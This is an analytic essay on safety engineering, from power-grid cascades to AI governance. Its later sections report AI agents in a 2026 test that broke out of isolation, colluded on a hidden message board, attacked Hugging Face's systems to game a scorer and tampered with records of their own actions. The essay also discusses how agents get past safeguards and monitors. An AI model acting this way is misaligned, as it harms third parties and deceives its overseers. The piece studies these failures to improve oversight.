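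A rising $r$ also doesn't prove that each failure makes the next more likely. Suppose 90 percent of initial outages happen on ordinary days, when $r$ is 0.1 at every step, and the rest happen in storms, when it is 0.7 at every step. The combined $r$ for the first four steps would be 0.16, 0.36, 0.61 and 0.68, similar to the real figures. It would rise because most cascades on ordinary days stop early, leaving mostly storm outages in the later steps. Grouping outages by time also counts two outages as one cascade when separate lightning strikes hit two lines half an hour apart.

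Dobson (2018), in *Finding a Zipf distribution and cascading propagation metric in utility line outage data*, looked at storms separately, using 14 years of records. He found that the chance of a cascade lasting exactly $k$ steps was proportional to

$$\frac{1}{k^s},$$

with $s$ about 2.2 during storms and 3.1 otherwise. Cascades of ten or more steps made up 3.7 percent of the total in storms and 0.4 percent at other times. In both groups, longer cascades were more likely to continue, so storms cannot be the whole explanation for the rising $r$.

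This result comes close to meeting the requirements for a science. Anyone with the records can measure $s$, and Dobson calculates that about 1,000 cascades are enough to estimate the share of long ones to within a factor of 1.5. This utility would take about two years to record that many. (Dobson gives 1.3 years, but he seems to have used the yearly number of outages instead of cascades.) Someone could publish the estimate and check it against the cascades of the next two years.

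The limits of the law are less clear. Dobson's data came from one utility, and he says the law might extend to other infrastructure, but that this needs testing. *The statistical spread of transmission outages on a fast protection time scale* (2024) fits the same kind of distribution to the number of lines that fail together in records from two US grids. It also notes that the formula allows failures of any size, although failures in any real grid have a maximum size.

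### Four explanations for one curve

The sizes of blackouts also follow a pattern. *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions* reports that among large North American blackouts, the chance of losing more than a given amount of power is inversely proportional to that amount, so doubling the amount halves the chance. This is a power law, and *Analysis of major failures in Europe's power grid* (2009) cites reports of power laws in Sweden, Norway, New Zealand and China. The pattern matters for planning because large blackouts can carry more total risk than medium-sized ones, as Carreras, Newman and Dobson (2016) found for the western North American grid in *North American Blackout Time Series Statistics and Implications for Blackout Risk*.

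Several mechanisms can produce this pattern, including a branching cascade with $r$ close to 1, so finding it in many countries does not establish a law of failure. In *Evidence for Self-Organized Criticality in a Time Series of Electric Power System Blackouts* (2004), Carreras, Newman and colleagues compared 15 years of blackouts with a model sandpile, which builds up until it slides and then builds up again, and found similar results. Carlson and Doyle explain power laws as a result of efficient design, and *Revisiting and modeling power-law distributions in empirical outage data of power systems* (2023) cites work that applies their model to blackouts.

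The fourth explanation has little to do with cascades. *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* (2020) measures US blackouts from 2002 to 2018 by the number of customers affected. The exponent of the power law was 1.31 for blackouts and 1.37 for the populations of US cities, a difference well within the margin of error. If a blackout usually cuts off a city, the curve may mainly reflect where Americans live. (This would not explain Dobson's results, since he counted steps in the failure of lines, not customers.)

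These explanations suggest different remedies. If the grid behaves like a sandpile, growing demand will use up any spare capacity engineers add. If Carlson and Doyle are right, engineers should look for threats the designers thought too rare to matter. If city size is the explanation, it would help to divide each city's supply so that one fault cannot cut off everyone. The curve alone cannot show which remedy will work. A better test, proposed by Dobson, Carreras and colleagues (2016) in *Obtaining Statistics of Cascading Line Outages Spreading in an Electric Transmission Network*, is to trace how real outages spread across the network and compare that with the models.

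Even a successful theory of blackouts would leave out many of the best-known accidents. The Mars Polar Lander probably crashed because of a missing software requirement. At Three Mile Island, the operators cut the flow of water because they misread the reactor's condition, and nobody knows how to count $r$ for a mistaken belief like theirs.

### Samples made up of disasters

Hindsight can bias the choice of examples in both Gall's anecdotes and the York team's cases, a problem that the power line records mostly avoid. Nearly all of the roughly 30 cases the York team considered were accidents, outbreaks or other failures. Judge and colleagues admit that hindsight can distort case studies, but think the breadth of their examples reduces the risk. Breadth does not reduce it, though, if people chose every example because it ended badly.

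As with drift, a feature found in nearly every disaster may be just as common in organisations that have had none. Even a real difference between the two groups is less useful for predicting disasters than it seems. Suppose investigators find unclear responsibility in 27 of 30 disasters, but in 30 percent of similar organisations that have had no disaster. If one organisation in 1,000 has a disaster, those with unclear responsibility would have a 0.3 percent risk, compared with 0.1 percent for all organisations.

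Epidemiologists face the same problem with rare diseases, so they compare patients with similar people who are well. Safety researchers could match each plant that had an accident with one of the same type, age and size that did not. They would then give analysts both plants' records up to the day before the accident, without saying which one had it. This would need far fewer plants than waiting for new accidents, but the analysts could use only documents written before anyone knew the outcome.

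### Knowledge of the technology

A more basic objection is that preventing an accident usually depends on knowing the particular technology. At the Fermi reactor, somebody needed to know that a zirconium sheet could come loose and block the flow of sodium. Before the Challenger launch, engineers needed to know how fast cold rubber springs back. A general theory might have prompted people to look for unexpected interactions, but it could not have supplied either fact. McDermid and colleagues report that some industries have reduced accidents for many years through sustained management and regulation, and those industries did not need a general science to do so.

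This is a good argument against general predictions, but a weaker one against general methods. Engineers use fault trees for chemical tanks, reactors and spacecraft. They use the same method to work out which questions to ask, then answer them from their knowledge of the particular technology.

Defenders of a general science can also reply that the same organisational causes recur across unrelated technologies. Local officials had warned about the waste heap above the school at Aberfan, and Boisjoly had warned about the O-rings at Thiokol. Judge and colleagues call such information "unknown knowns", because somebody in the system has it but the decision-makers do not know it or do not act on it. They think finding this information would be a quick way to improve safety.

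These cases also come from disasters, so they cannot show how often ignored warnings lead to harm. But the idea is easier to test than most. Researchers could measure how long written safety warnings wait for a decision in hospitals, refineries and airlines, and then see whether the slower organisations in each industry have more accidents for the same amount of work. If the slower ones do, that would be a modest general law. Speed would not be enough on its own, though, since Walters answered Kelly's memo about Davis-Besse in nine days and his answer was wrong.

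## Do the theories apply to AI systems?

AI companies, too, have now had warnings that failed to prevent an incident. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. (An agent is an AI model that works through a task on a computer in many steps, with little human direction.) An OpenAI team had seen early signs of the same behaviour in late May. The case resembles Davis-Besse, but that doesn't establish that theories about reactors and spacecraft apply to AI.

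### The case for applying them

Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology drew seven lessons for AI from Leveson's work in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The central idea is that improving the model alone cannot make an AI system safe. A hazard analysis also has to cover the people who use the system, the people it affects and the institutions around it. The lessons rest on decades of experience with older automation. AI is also software that people put in charge of things, so similar problems are likely, but this is an inference from other technologies.

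Kroll and colleagues argue that benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, measure a component, whereas safety depends on the whole system around it. Their example is an American healthcare program that used machine learning to decide which patients needed extra care, with the cost of treatment as the measure of how ill someone was. Black patients spend far less on health care for equivalent conditions, so the program underestimated their needs, a problem the developers missed even though they had worried about bias. Suppose two equally ill patients cost $10,000 and $7,000 a year to treat. A program that predicts both costs perfectly will still rank the second patient below the first.

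OpenAI found stronger evidence for the same point after the Hugging Face incident, when it measured how readily a model would compromise computer systems during this kind of test. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that this tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT customers get. A safety score for the model alone would not have shown that difference.

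Barkett and colleagues apply the theory of drift. They identify four mechanisms in earlier disasters and look for each in AI laboratories:

| Mechanism | Main earlier case | What they see in AI laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | Challenger | Competition makes safety tests look like delays, and people who urge caution have to prove their case |
| False assurance from past success | Challenger | Each release without a disaster makes it harder to argue for stricter standards |
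| Structural secrecy | Three Mile Island | Safety researchers' concerns may not reach the people who decide on releases |
| Erosion of independent oversight | Boeing 737 MAX, where Boeing employees did much of the regulator's certification work | Companies write, run and enforce their own safety tests |

They offer some evidence beyond the resemblance. Safety researchers have left several laboratories and said publicly that products came first, and companies have revised their own safety policies. But Barkett and colleagues concede that organisations learning under difficult conditions could leave the same record. ("Erosion" is also an odd word for AI, which never had strong outside oversight to lose.)

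The theories suggest a partial test of whether AI companies are learning or drifting. Changes to their safety policies should follow new findings about safety if the companies are learning, and moves by competitors if they are drifting. Drift should also make the policies more permissive.

Coincidence could easily spoil this test. If rivals release major models at random, about once every three weeks, the chance that at least one release falls in the four weeks before any given policy change is

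$$1-e^{-4/3} \approx 74\%,$$

even if the two have nothing to do with each other. Researchers could deal with this by comparing changes that loosen the rules with changes that tighten them, since coincidence should affect both equally.

### The case against

People on aircraft carriers and in air traffic control know almost everything technical about their work, but nobody knows a large AI model that well. Barkett and colleagues point out that engineers could inspect an O-ring and measure the erosion, but with AI it is often unclear whether odd behaviour is a warning or normal. A reliability engineer writes in Surfing Complexity's *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026) that agents can do complex work and still behave in ways no human would have expected.

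This is a good reason not to copy high reliability organisations wholesale, but it does little to undermine Perrow's theory, which is about systems that people do not fully understand. People can also follow some of the carriers' habits with very little knowledge. For example, a sailor who suspects danger can halt flying without being able to explain the danger. Stopping an AI test is also usually safe, unlike stopping the pumps at Three Mile Island.

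AI systems also change faster than people gain experience with them. If agents complete 30,000 tasks without a serious incident, their developer can be 95 percent confident that the rate of serious incidents is below one in 10,000 tasks. When a new model replaces them a few months later, the developer must either start counting again or assume that the new model behaves like the old one. Risk can even change during a single task. *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026) reports the view of Daniel Alabi, an engineer at the University of Illinois, that OpenAI assessed its model's risk only once, at the start of the test, and should have reassessed it each time the agents gained a new ability.

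One reply is that companies can run AI tests very cheaply. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents within days, while NASA flew the shuttle 135 times in thirty years. But this helps only if the tests resemble later use, and many copies of one model given the same tasks may repeat the same behaviour. The better reply is that organisations change more slowly than models. Deadlines, divided responsibility and the temptation to trust a good record will probably outlast any particular model.

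The most serious objection is that a capable AI system, unlike a pump, may look for ways around its safeguards. Suppose two barriers each independently stop 99 of every 100 attempts to get past them. An agent that has to pass both in a single attempt will need 10,000 attempts on average. If it can keep its progress after passing the first barrier, it will need only about 200, 100 for each barrier. Agents that share their discoveries can divide those 200 attempts among themselves.

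Kroll and colleagues argue that AI is not novel enough to stop traditional ideas of safety from working. Given the objection, that is too confident for some methods, since a fault tree with fixed probabilities would be badly wrong here. But security engineers have always worked against opponents who look for gaps, and STPA does not assume that failures are random. An analyst can ask how a controller might receive false information without assuming a broken sensor. Barriers also remain useful, especially if an attempt to get past the first one alerts somebody who can stop an attempt on the second.

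AI companies might also copy the paperwork of safety engineering and leave out the part that works. Kroll and colleagues warn against "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals", among which they count audits and documentation that cover only the model. The Nimrod's safety case shows that experienced engineers can make the same mistake. An AI company could guard against it by recording what each review changed. If fifty reviews in a row have neither delayed a release nor altered a safeguard, the company's models may be excellent, but it should test whether the reviewers can find faults by giving them a model with a known one.

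### A release decision analysed with STPA

STPA might be applied, for example, to a company's decision to release a new model that can write and run programs. The loss to prevent would be serious harm to people outside the company, and the hazard would be that customers can use the model while its safeguards do not stop it from attacking other people's computers.

The controller is a release committee, which can approve the model, limit who uses it or withdraw it. Before the release, its feedback consists of test results and reports from outside testers. Afterwards it also receives monitoring data and complaints. Its process model is what its members believe about the model's abilities and safeguards. An unsafe action of each type might be:

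| How the action is unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given | The committee does not withdraw the model after monitoring shows that it has attacked another company |
| Given when it should not be | The committee approves a model that can get past its safeguards |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The committee approves the release before testers have examined the final version |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The committee limits access to a few customers, but lifts the limit before they have used the model enough to reveal rare problems |

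The analyst then asks why a careful committee would approve a model that can get past its safeguards. Perhaps the testers passed an early version, and engineers later connected the model to the internet. The committee still sees a pass in the report, but that result applies only to the version and tools tested. Similarly, the valve light at Three Mile Island correctly showed the signal sent to the valve, but not whether the valve had closed. The remedy is to record the version and tools tested in every report, and to block the release of any other combination.

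In another scenario, the model has altered the record of its own test. The company could then require testers to keep the record somewhere the model cannot write to. A list of faulty components would probably include neither scenario.

Such an analysis takes a lot of expert time. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), Simon Mylius developed scenarios for only some of the unsafe actions he identified. He suggests that language models could take over some of the work, and he recommends using STPA to complement model evaluations and other existing methods.

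### The break-in at Hugging Face

The OpenAI agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can attack software through a specified weakness. An agent proves it succeeded by retrieving a hidden string of characters. OpenAI ran the test in an environment it intended to be isolated. It switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests to measure the most the models could do.

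*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents then exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack. Nearly all of them ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research.

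Many had tasks that were probably impossible. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

The agents soon found a way to produce the hidden strings without carrying out the attacks the test required. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym, and their written reasoning shows that they expected an automated scorer to check their method as well. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about that scorer. OpenAI had never included the check, so the agents could have received full marks without breaking into Hugging Face.

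OpenAI's technical report gives most of what is public about who knew what:

| Date in 2026 | What people knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and saw forbidden internet access | The leaders of incident response still did not appreciate the board's existence or importance in early July |
| 27 June | After an automated alert, responders traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run and an improvised message board | On-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run |
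| 5 July | Responders found that someone had taken administrator control of an internal service | They took the service offline, and OpenAI rebuilt it |
| 7 July | OpenAI had fixed the weaknesses it knew about | It resumed the tests, and agents were back on the internet the next day |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an intrusion | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
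| 19–20 July | An alert led OpenAI to its agents' activity, and stolen credentials linked them to Hugging Face | OpenAI stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |

The attack on Hugging Face itself ran from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI's responders could have pressed for a halt two weeks earlier, and whoever approved the restart on 7 July could have refused. After that, nobody at OpenAI intervened until the attack was over. Hugging Face could only defend its own systems, and it shut the agents out on 13 July, six days before OpenAI noticed them.

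Nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed this account of its staff. Wijk and colleagues agreed with OpenAI on a scope that excluded the company's response and the adequacy of its safeguards. They had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse it. They report that the model made errors, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. Anyone who uses language models for STPA will probably face the same difficulty.

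### A normal accident?

Nine days before OpenAI and METR published their reports, the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) argued that such events are inevitable in complicated technology and that society should learn from them. It compared the incident to the Morris worm, a student's experiment that halted about a tenth of the machines on the internet in 1988.

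The incident does have the interactive complexity that Perrow described. OpenAI had trained the research model to persist and to work with other agents, which are both useful qualities. It accidentally gave the agents some impossible tasks, and the agents shared a service that OpenAI had provided for an ordinary purpose. None of these conditions was alarming by itself. OpenAI calls the combination "a rare and unexpected confluence of events".

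This behaviour was less rare than that suggests. OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that these models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. Other companies' agents have also done so.

The coupling was also loose most of the time. The last stage was fast, with the agents going from one foothold to control over several groups of Hugging Face's computers in less than 13 hours. But more than six weeks had passed since the first sightings, and OpenAI would have lost only time and money by stopping the test. Perrow's theory is about trouble that spreads before anyone can work out what is happening. On 27 June the responders had worked out a good deal of it, so this reading is the weakest of the four.

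### What the agents were pursuing

Another explanation is that the models had misaligned goals (ones that differ from what their developers intended). Early reports left this open. In July, Fortune (2026) suggested that the models might not have considered their work cheating.

The transcripts contradict that. The instructions told agents to use only the specified weakness, and many wrote that the attack was outside their task or unethical before joining it. One called it "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. At least 96 transcripts show agents tampering with the record of their own actions, apparently to test on a small scale ways to fool the scorer. One of the investigators, giving a personal view in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the incident a major warning shot.

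OpenAI found that this behavior likely began in training. Agents sometimes earned rewards after probing systems they had no legitimate reason to access, which made them more likely to probe again. Over one training run, both this probing and the more serious kinds of forbidden communication increased.

Critics object to language that attributes feelings to the agents. Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, complains of accounts in which agents are "giddy with excitement", and Ann Dooms, a professor at the Brussels university VUB, says that such language was encouraged. They have a point, but this explanation doesn't require agents to have feelings, only that they kept working towards a passing score in ways their instructions prohibited.

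It is harder to say how general the tendency was. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the board joined the attack, but Wijk and colleagues counted only agents that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand, which excludes any that looked at it and left. Some agents refused, and one wrote that the activity was "clearly unethical".

### The monitors that were not running

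Haldar sees a systems problem more than an alignment problem, and IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) points to gaps in monitoring and governance. The best evidence for this reading is that OpenAI did not use its chain-of-thought monitors on these tests, though it already used them on many training runs and on most of its internal coding agents. These monitors are programs that read the reasoning a model writes as it works and flag signs of misbehaviour.

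OpenAI had a reason to switch off the filters, since they would have blocked the attacks it wanted to measure. That reason does not apply to a monitor that reads without blocking anything. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate may be somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring with the incident in mind. But the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, so there was plenty of evidence for even a mediocre monitor to detect.

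OpenAI says in its defence that it had tested the isolation and that the agents exploited weaknesses nobody knew about. That explains how the agents got out, but not why nobody noticed for twelve days after the restart. Designers use defence in depth because they expect to miss something. OpenAI is now writing clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, which suggests that the old rules were not clear enough. In STPA's terms, the restart was a control action based on a faulty process model. The people responsible thought they had repaired a compromised service, but the behaviour that had compromised it was unchanged.

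Misaligned goals explain why the agents went beyond their instructions, and missing precautions explain why nothing stopped them. The weak isolation would have done no harm that week if the agents had followed their instructions, and they would not have reached Hugging Face in July if someone had stopped the run on 27 June. Better precautions were the easier remedy in this case, but they may not remain sufficient. Even if the customer version's instructions and software cut the number of attackers a hundredfold, from 700 to seven, one capable attacker may be enough to cause harm. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers expect security controls alone to fall short as agents improve.

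### Signs of drift

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes how OpenAI missed several signals and failed to act on them. Two of them fit the theory of drift well. On 27 June, staff saw agents doing something forbidden and let the run continue. The responders knew about a message board that day, but eight days later the leaders in charge did not appreciate that it existed or why it mattered. Vaughan's idea of structural secrecy describes this gap, which can arise without anyone hiding anything.

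The rest of the pattern is missing. Vaughan could trace through years of documents how NASA's engineers accepted deeper and deeper erosion. The public record of OpenAI's decisions covers about six weeks, and two of those decisions look like acceptance: the advice of 27 June and the restart. On 5 July the responders shut the service down rather than accept the danger. Forbidden behaviour also grew during training, but OpenAI discovered this only afterwards, so it was not drift in Vaughan's sense.

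OpenAI has reported the advice of 27 June but not the reasons for it, which would be the most useful evidence for distinguishing drift from a simple lack of precautions. If the on-call staff had seen agents break out of bounds many times and had come to regard it as part of testing, that would be the normalisation of deviance. If they had never seen it happen and had no rule to consult, OpenAI had not prepared them.

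## What safety engineering suggests for the institutions that govern AI

OpenAI could choose whether to publish the reasons for the advice of 27 June. An airline has no such choice after a crash, because the NTSB investigates without needing the airline's consent. Other hazardous industries also have outside inspectors, compulsory incident reports, safety cases and people with the authority to stop work. Governments and AI companies are starting to copy these institutions, and it matters which versions they copy because each kind of institution has failed somewhere.

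### Delegated certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. A second crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019 and killed 157. In both cases a program called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to faulty sensor data, and the pilots could not override it.

Barkett and colleagues trace the program to a commercial decision. When Airbus announced a new version of its A320, Boeing put larger engines on the existing 737, which was faster and cheaper than designing a new aircraft and spared airlines expensive simulator training. The engines changed how the aircraft handled, and MCAS was supposed to compensate. At first, MCAS could act only in rare situations when the nose was pointing steeply up. Boeing later gave it more authority and let it rely on a single sensor, judging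 each change acceptable at the time.

The FAA, which certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017, lets manufacturers' employees do much of the certification work on its behalf. By 2016 it had delegated 87 percent of the MAX's certification to Boeing, including the flight controls that contained MCAS, according to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. He also found that the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA were not independent enough under this arrangement.

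The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) blames "regulatory capture", meaning that the FAA had grown too close to the company it regulated. Democratic staff wrote it, and Republicans on the committee called it partisan, as Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* reports. But the inspector general's findings support the same conclusion.

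He also found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, so following it more carefully would not have been enough. Somebody outside Boeing needed to understand MCAS well enough to ask what would happen if its one sensor failed.

Delegation can work. The FAA and Boeing had worked together for decades with generally good results, and flying became much safer over that time. Delegation becomes dangerous when the regulator can no longer check the work it hands over. That was still a risk in 2021, when the FAA was short of engineers and had not set up thorough oversight of Boeing's delegated staff, according to Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021).

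AI companies have more freedom than Boeing had. Boeing's employees at least had to apply the FAA's rules, while AI companies mostly test their models against standards they wrote themselves.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Outside auditors are the usual remedy, but the company being audited normally hires them. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to hire an auditor, who measures their pollution in three seasons each year and reports to the state regulator. Auditors needed technical degrees and a new certificate every two years, could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. Despite these rules, audits often sold for less than it cost to take the measurements, so some auditors probably never took them.

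Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement over two years. They used all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and put a random half of them under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
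- Independent technicians made unannounced visits to repeat 20 percent of the auditor's readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the technicians'.

Under the old rules, 29 percent of the readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit, and many of these were only just below it. Under the new rules, the share fell by 23 percentage points, to about 6 percent. The improvement held when Duflo and colleagues compared the same auditors' work under both sets of rules, so it did not come from using more honest people. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants, which the regulator punished most severely, made the largest cuts.

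The experiment tested the four changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues also warn that the result may not hold in other industries. Even so, it is unusually good evidence because the researchers measured the pollution itself as well as checking the paperwork. It suggests that certificates and term limits do little while the company can still choose a more obliging auditor.

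### What inspections achieve

Government inspections have a smaller measured effect. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 Californian workplaces that inspectors had picked at random with 409 similar ones they had not picked. Injuries fell by 9.4 percent relative to the comparison group (95 percent confidence interval 2.1 to 17.7 percent), and the cost of injuries fell by 26 percent. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced jobs or sales. A U.S. Department of Labor review with the same title rates this evidence as only moderate, because the researchers chose the comparison workplaces by matching instead of at random.

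The same team later studied 13,251 workplaces that had been in a lottery for federal inspections. According to *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, by Arnold Ventures, which funded the work, the selected workplaces had 3 percent fewer serious injuries over four years, a result just short of statistical significance ($p=0.07$). Some selected workplaces were never inspected. Among those that were, the estimated reduction was 4 percent, or 0.8 injuries per inspection. Each inspection cost about $3,400, so if the effect is real, the government spent about $4,250 for each serious injury prevented.

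Inspections therefore probably help modestly. Inspecting an AI company would be harder than inspecting a factory. A factory inspector can see that a saw has no guard, but touring an AI company's office wouldn't reveal that a model tends to attack other people's computers.

### Audits of AI companies

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that auditors examine a company's training, security, internal use of models and safety decisions, as well as its finished products. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, the first of which matches the best current practice. At the second, which they want the leading companies to reach soon, auditors see more confidential information and rely less on what the company tells them. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to carry out an audit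 at the third or fourth level.

They also recommend accrediting auditors, making them disclose their financial ties, and creating a body to oversee them. Gujarat already had certificates and penalties, and its audits were still unreliable. The most promising part of the proposal is therefore one that Brundage and colleagues leave open, a way of paying auditors that makes them less dependent on the companies they audit. (Several of the contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, so they may gain from a larger market for audits.)

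A government could copy Gujarat more directly. It could charge AI companies a levy, assign auditors from an approved list, and pay a second team to repeat some of the tests. The second team would have to repeat a larger share than in Gujarat, because there are so few leading AI companies. If it rechecks each audit with probability $q$, an auditor who does $n$ audits a year escapes every recheck with probability

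$$(1-q)^n.$$

An audit team in Gujarat could have up to 15 clients, and with $q$ at 20 percent, a team with that many would escape 3.5 percent of the time. An AI auditor with five clients would escape 33 percent of the time at the same $q$. Reducing that to 3.5 percent would require raising $q$ to about 49 percent.

Illinois's law on frontier AI (the most capable models), SB 315, requires audits. Gujarat's experience suggests that how well these audits work will depend largely on who picks and pays the auditors. According to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*, a bill in the House of Representatives called the FRONTIER Act would have the Government Accountability Office report every year on whether auditors remain independent of AI companies. The reports would expose a problem like Gujarat's but would not by themselves fix it.

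The government could also do the work itself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that this might be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier laboratories.

### Why Hugging Face fell below the reporting threshold

California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws that require frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents", which they define identically. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain why the break-in at Hugging Face might not qualify. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates a materially higher risk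 of catastrophe.

Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, when nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had hidden anything. Investigators have since found transcripts of agents tampering with the record of their own actions, which strengthens the case for deception. The last condition is still hard to meet. Zaheed Kara's September 2026 policy brief for GovAI, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, reports that Californian officials said the incident did not reach the state's threshold.

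This condition requires a company to judge whether an event points to a higher risk of catastrophe before reporting it, but that judgment often takes an investigation, which the report is meant to start. A rule that mainly covers harm also leaves out most of the evidence. In the toxic tank example, there were 99 near misses for every overflow, so a law that covered only overflows would miss 99 percent of the warnings.

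The European Union's rules have different gaps. They cover serious harm to property, but lawyers appear to read "property" here as physical objects, and the attack damaged none. The Institute for Law and AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says the European Commission has noticed this mismatch and tries to work around it for cybersecurity in its guidelines on AI models. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, but according to GovAI, EU rules do not require an independent investigation of such an incident or require developers to share what they learn with one another.

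GovAI recommends mandatory reporting of near misses and of incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of the most serious events, rules on what data companies must keep, and checks that companies have fixed what went wrong. These recommendations closely follow aviation practice. The requirement to keep data may matter even more for AI, because investigators can't reconstruct an AI agent's reasoning from physical evidence.

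Voluntary disclosure has another drawback. Arnold and Llerena point out that a company that reveals a lot attracts more scrutiny than one that reveals little. OpenAI's report on Hugging Face gave its critics most of their material, which could discourage a rival from publishing a similar report.

### The federal disclosure process

In July 2025, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* found no agreed definition of an AI incident. US agencies now have one for an important class of cases. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how quickly this happened. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a real State Department website after a practice form failed to load. The White House's new AI task force then said that developers must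 immediately disclose incidents involving their models. At its first formal meeting, the task force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing the disclosure process.

The next day the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and two security agencies published guidance on preparing for and responding to incidents during training and testing. They define a control incident as an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise its operator's controls. It counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. A control near miss is an event that creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident.

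The message board and forbidden internet access that an OpenAI team saw in late May would probably have counted as at least a near miss under these definitions, as would the events of 27 June. A report on either could have reached the agencies before the attack began on 11 July. But the guidance is voluntary, and someone at OpenAI would have had to recognise that the events met the definitions.

A reporting deadline that starts when a company detects an incident can also favor companies that rarely look for incidents, since they will have fewer deadlines to miss. In another case, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, but Anthropic didn't detect it until late September and told the police in early October. The FRONTIER Act would require reports within 72 hours, and three of its four triggers require no harm, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. The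 Act would need to be paired with a duty to monitor.

Companies may also fear that lawyers will use a frank report against them. US aviation protects pilots who report their own mistakes, and GovAI suggests testing similar protection for AI developers. The protection should not cover every case, because a company that ignored a warning for six weeks has much more to hide than a pilot who strays off course. The aviation rule already excludes accidents and deliberate violations, and an AI rule could do the same.

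### A board to investigate incidents

On 18 November 2026, a Republican and a Democrat in the House of Representatives introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the bill would set up a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board to examine significant incidents, identify root causes and recommend improvements. The board could not regulate or punish anyone, and its reviews would not assign civil or criminal liability.

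In these respects the board resembles the NTSB, but it would need a majority vote to open an investigation, whereas the NTSB investigates every civil aviation accident. The board would also sit inside the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, one of the two security agencies that wrote the October guidance with NIST. If a company followed the guidance and still had a serious incident, the board would have to judge its parent agency's advice. The NTSB avoids this kind of conflict because it is independent.

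The bill's name is also unfortunate. An investigator looking for the root cause of the Hugging Face incident could settle on the weak isolation, the training rewards or the missing monitors, and each would lead to a different remedy.

### Safety cases before training continues

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce a safety case before frontier training continues. This would shift the burden of proof onto developers, as safety cases do for operators in the nuclear and offshore oil industries. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports an earlier, similar recommendation from researchers called "affirmative safety", in which developers must show that their activities keep certain risks below limits set in advance.

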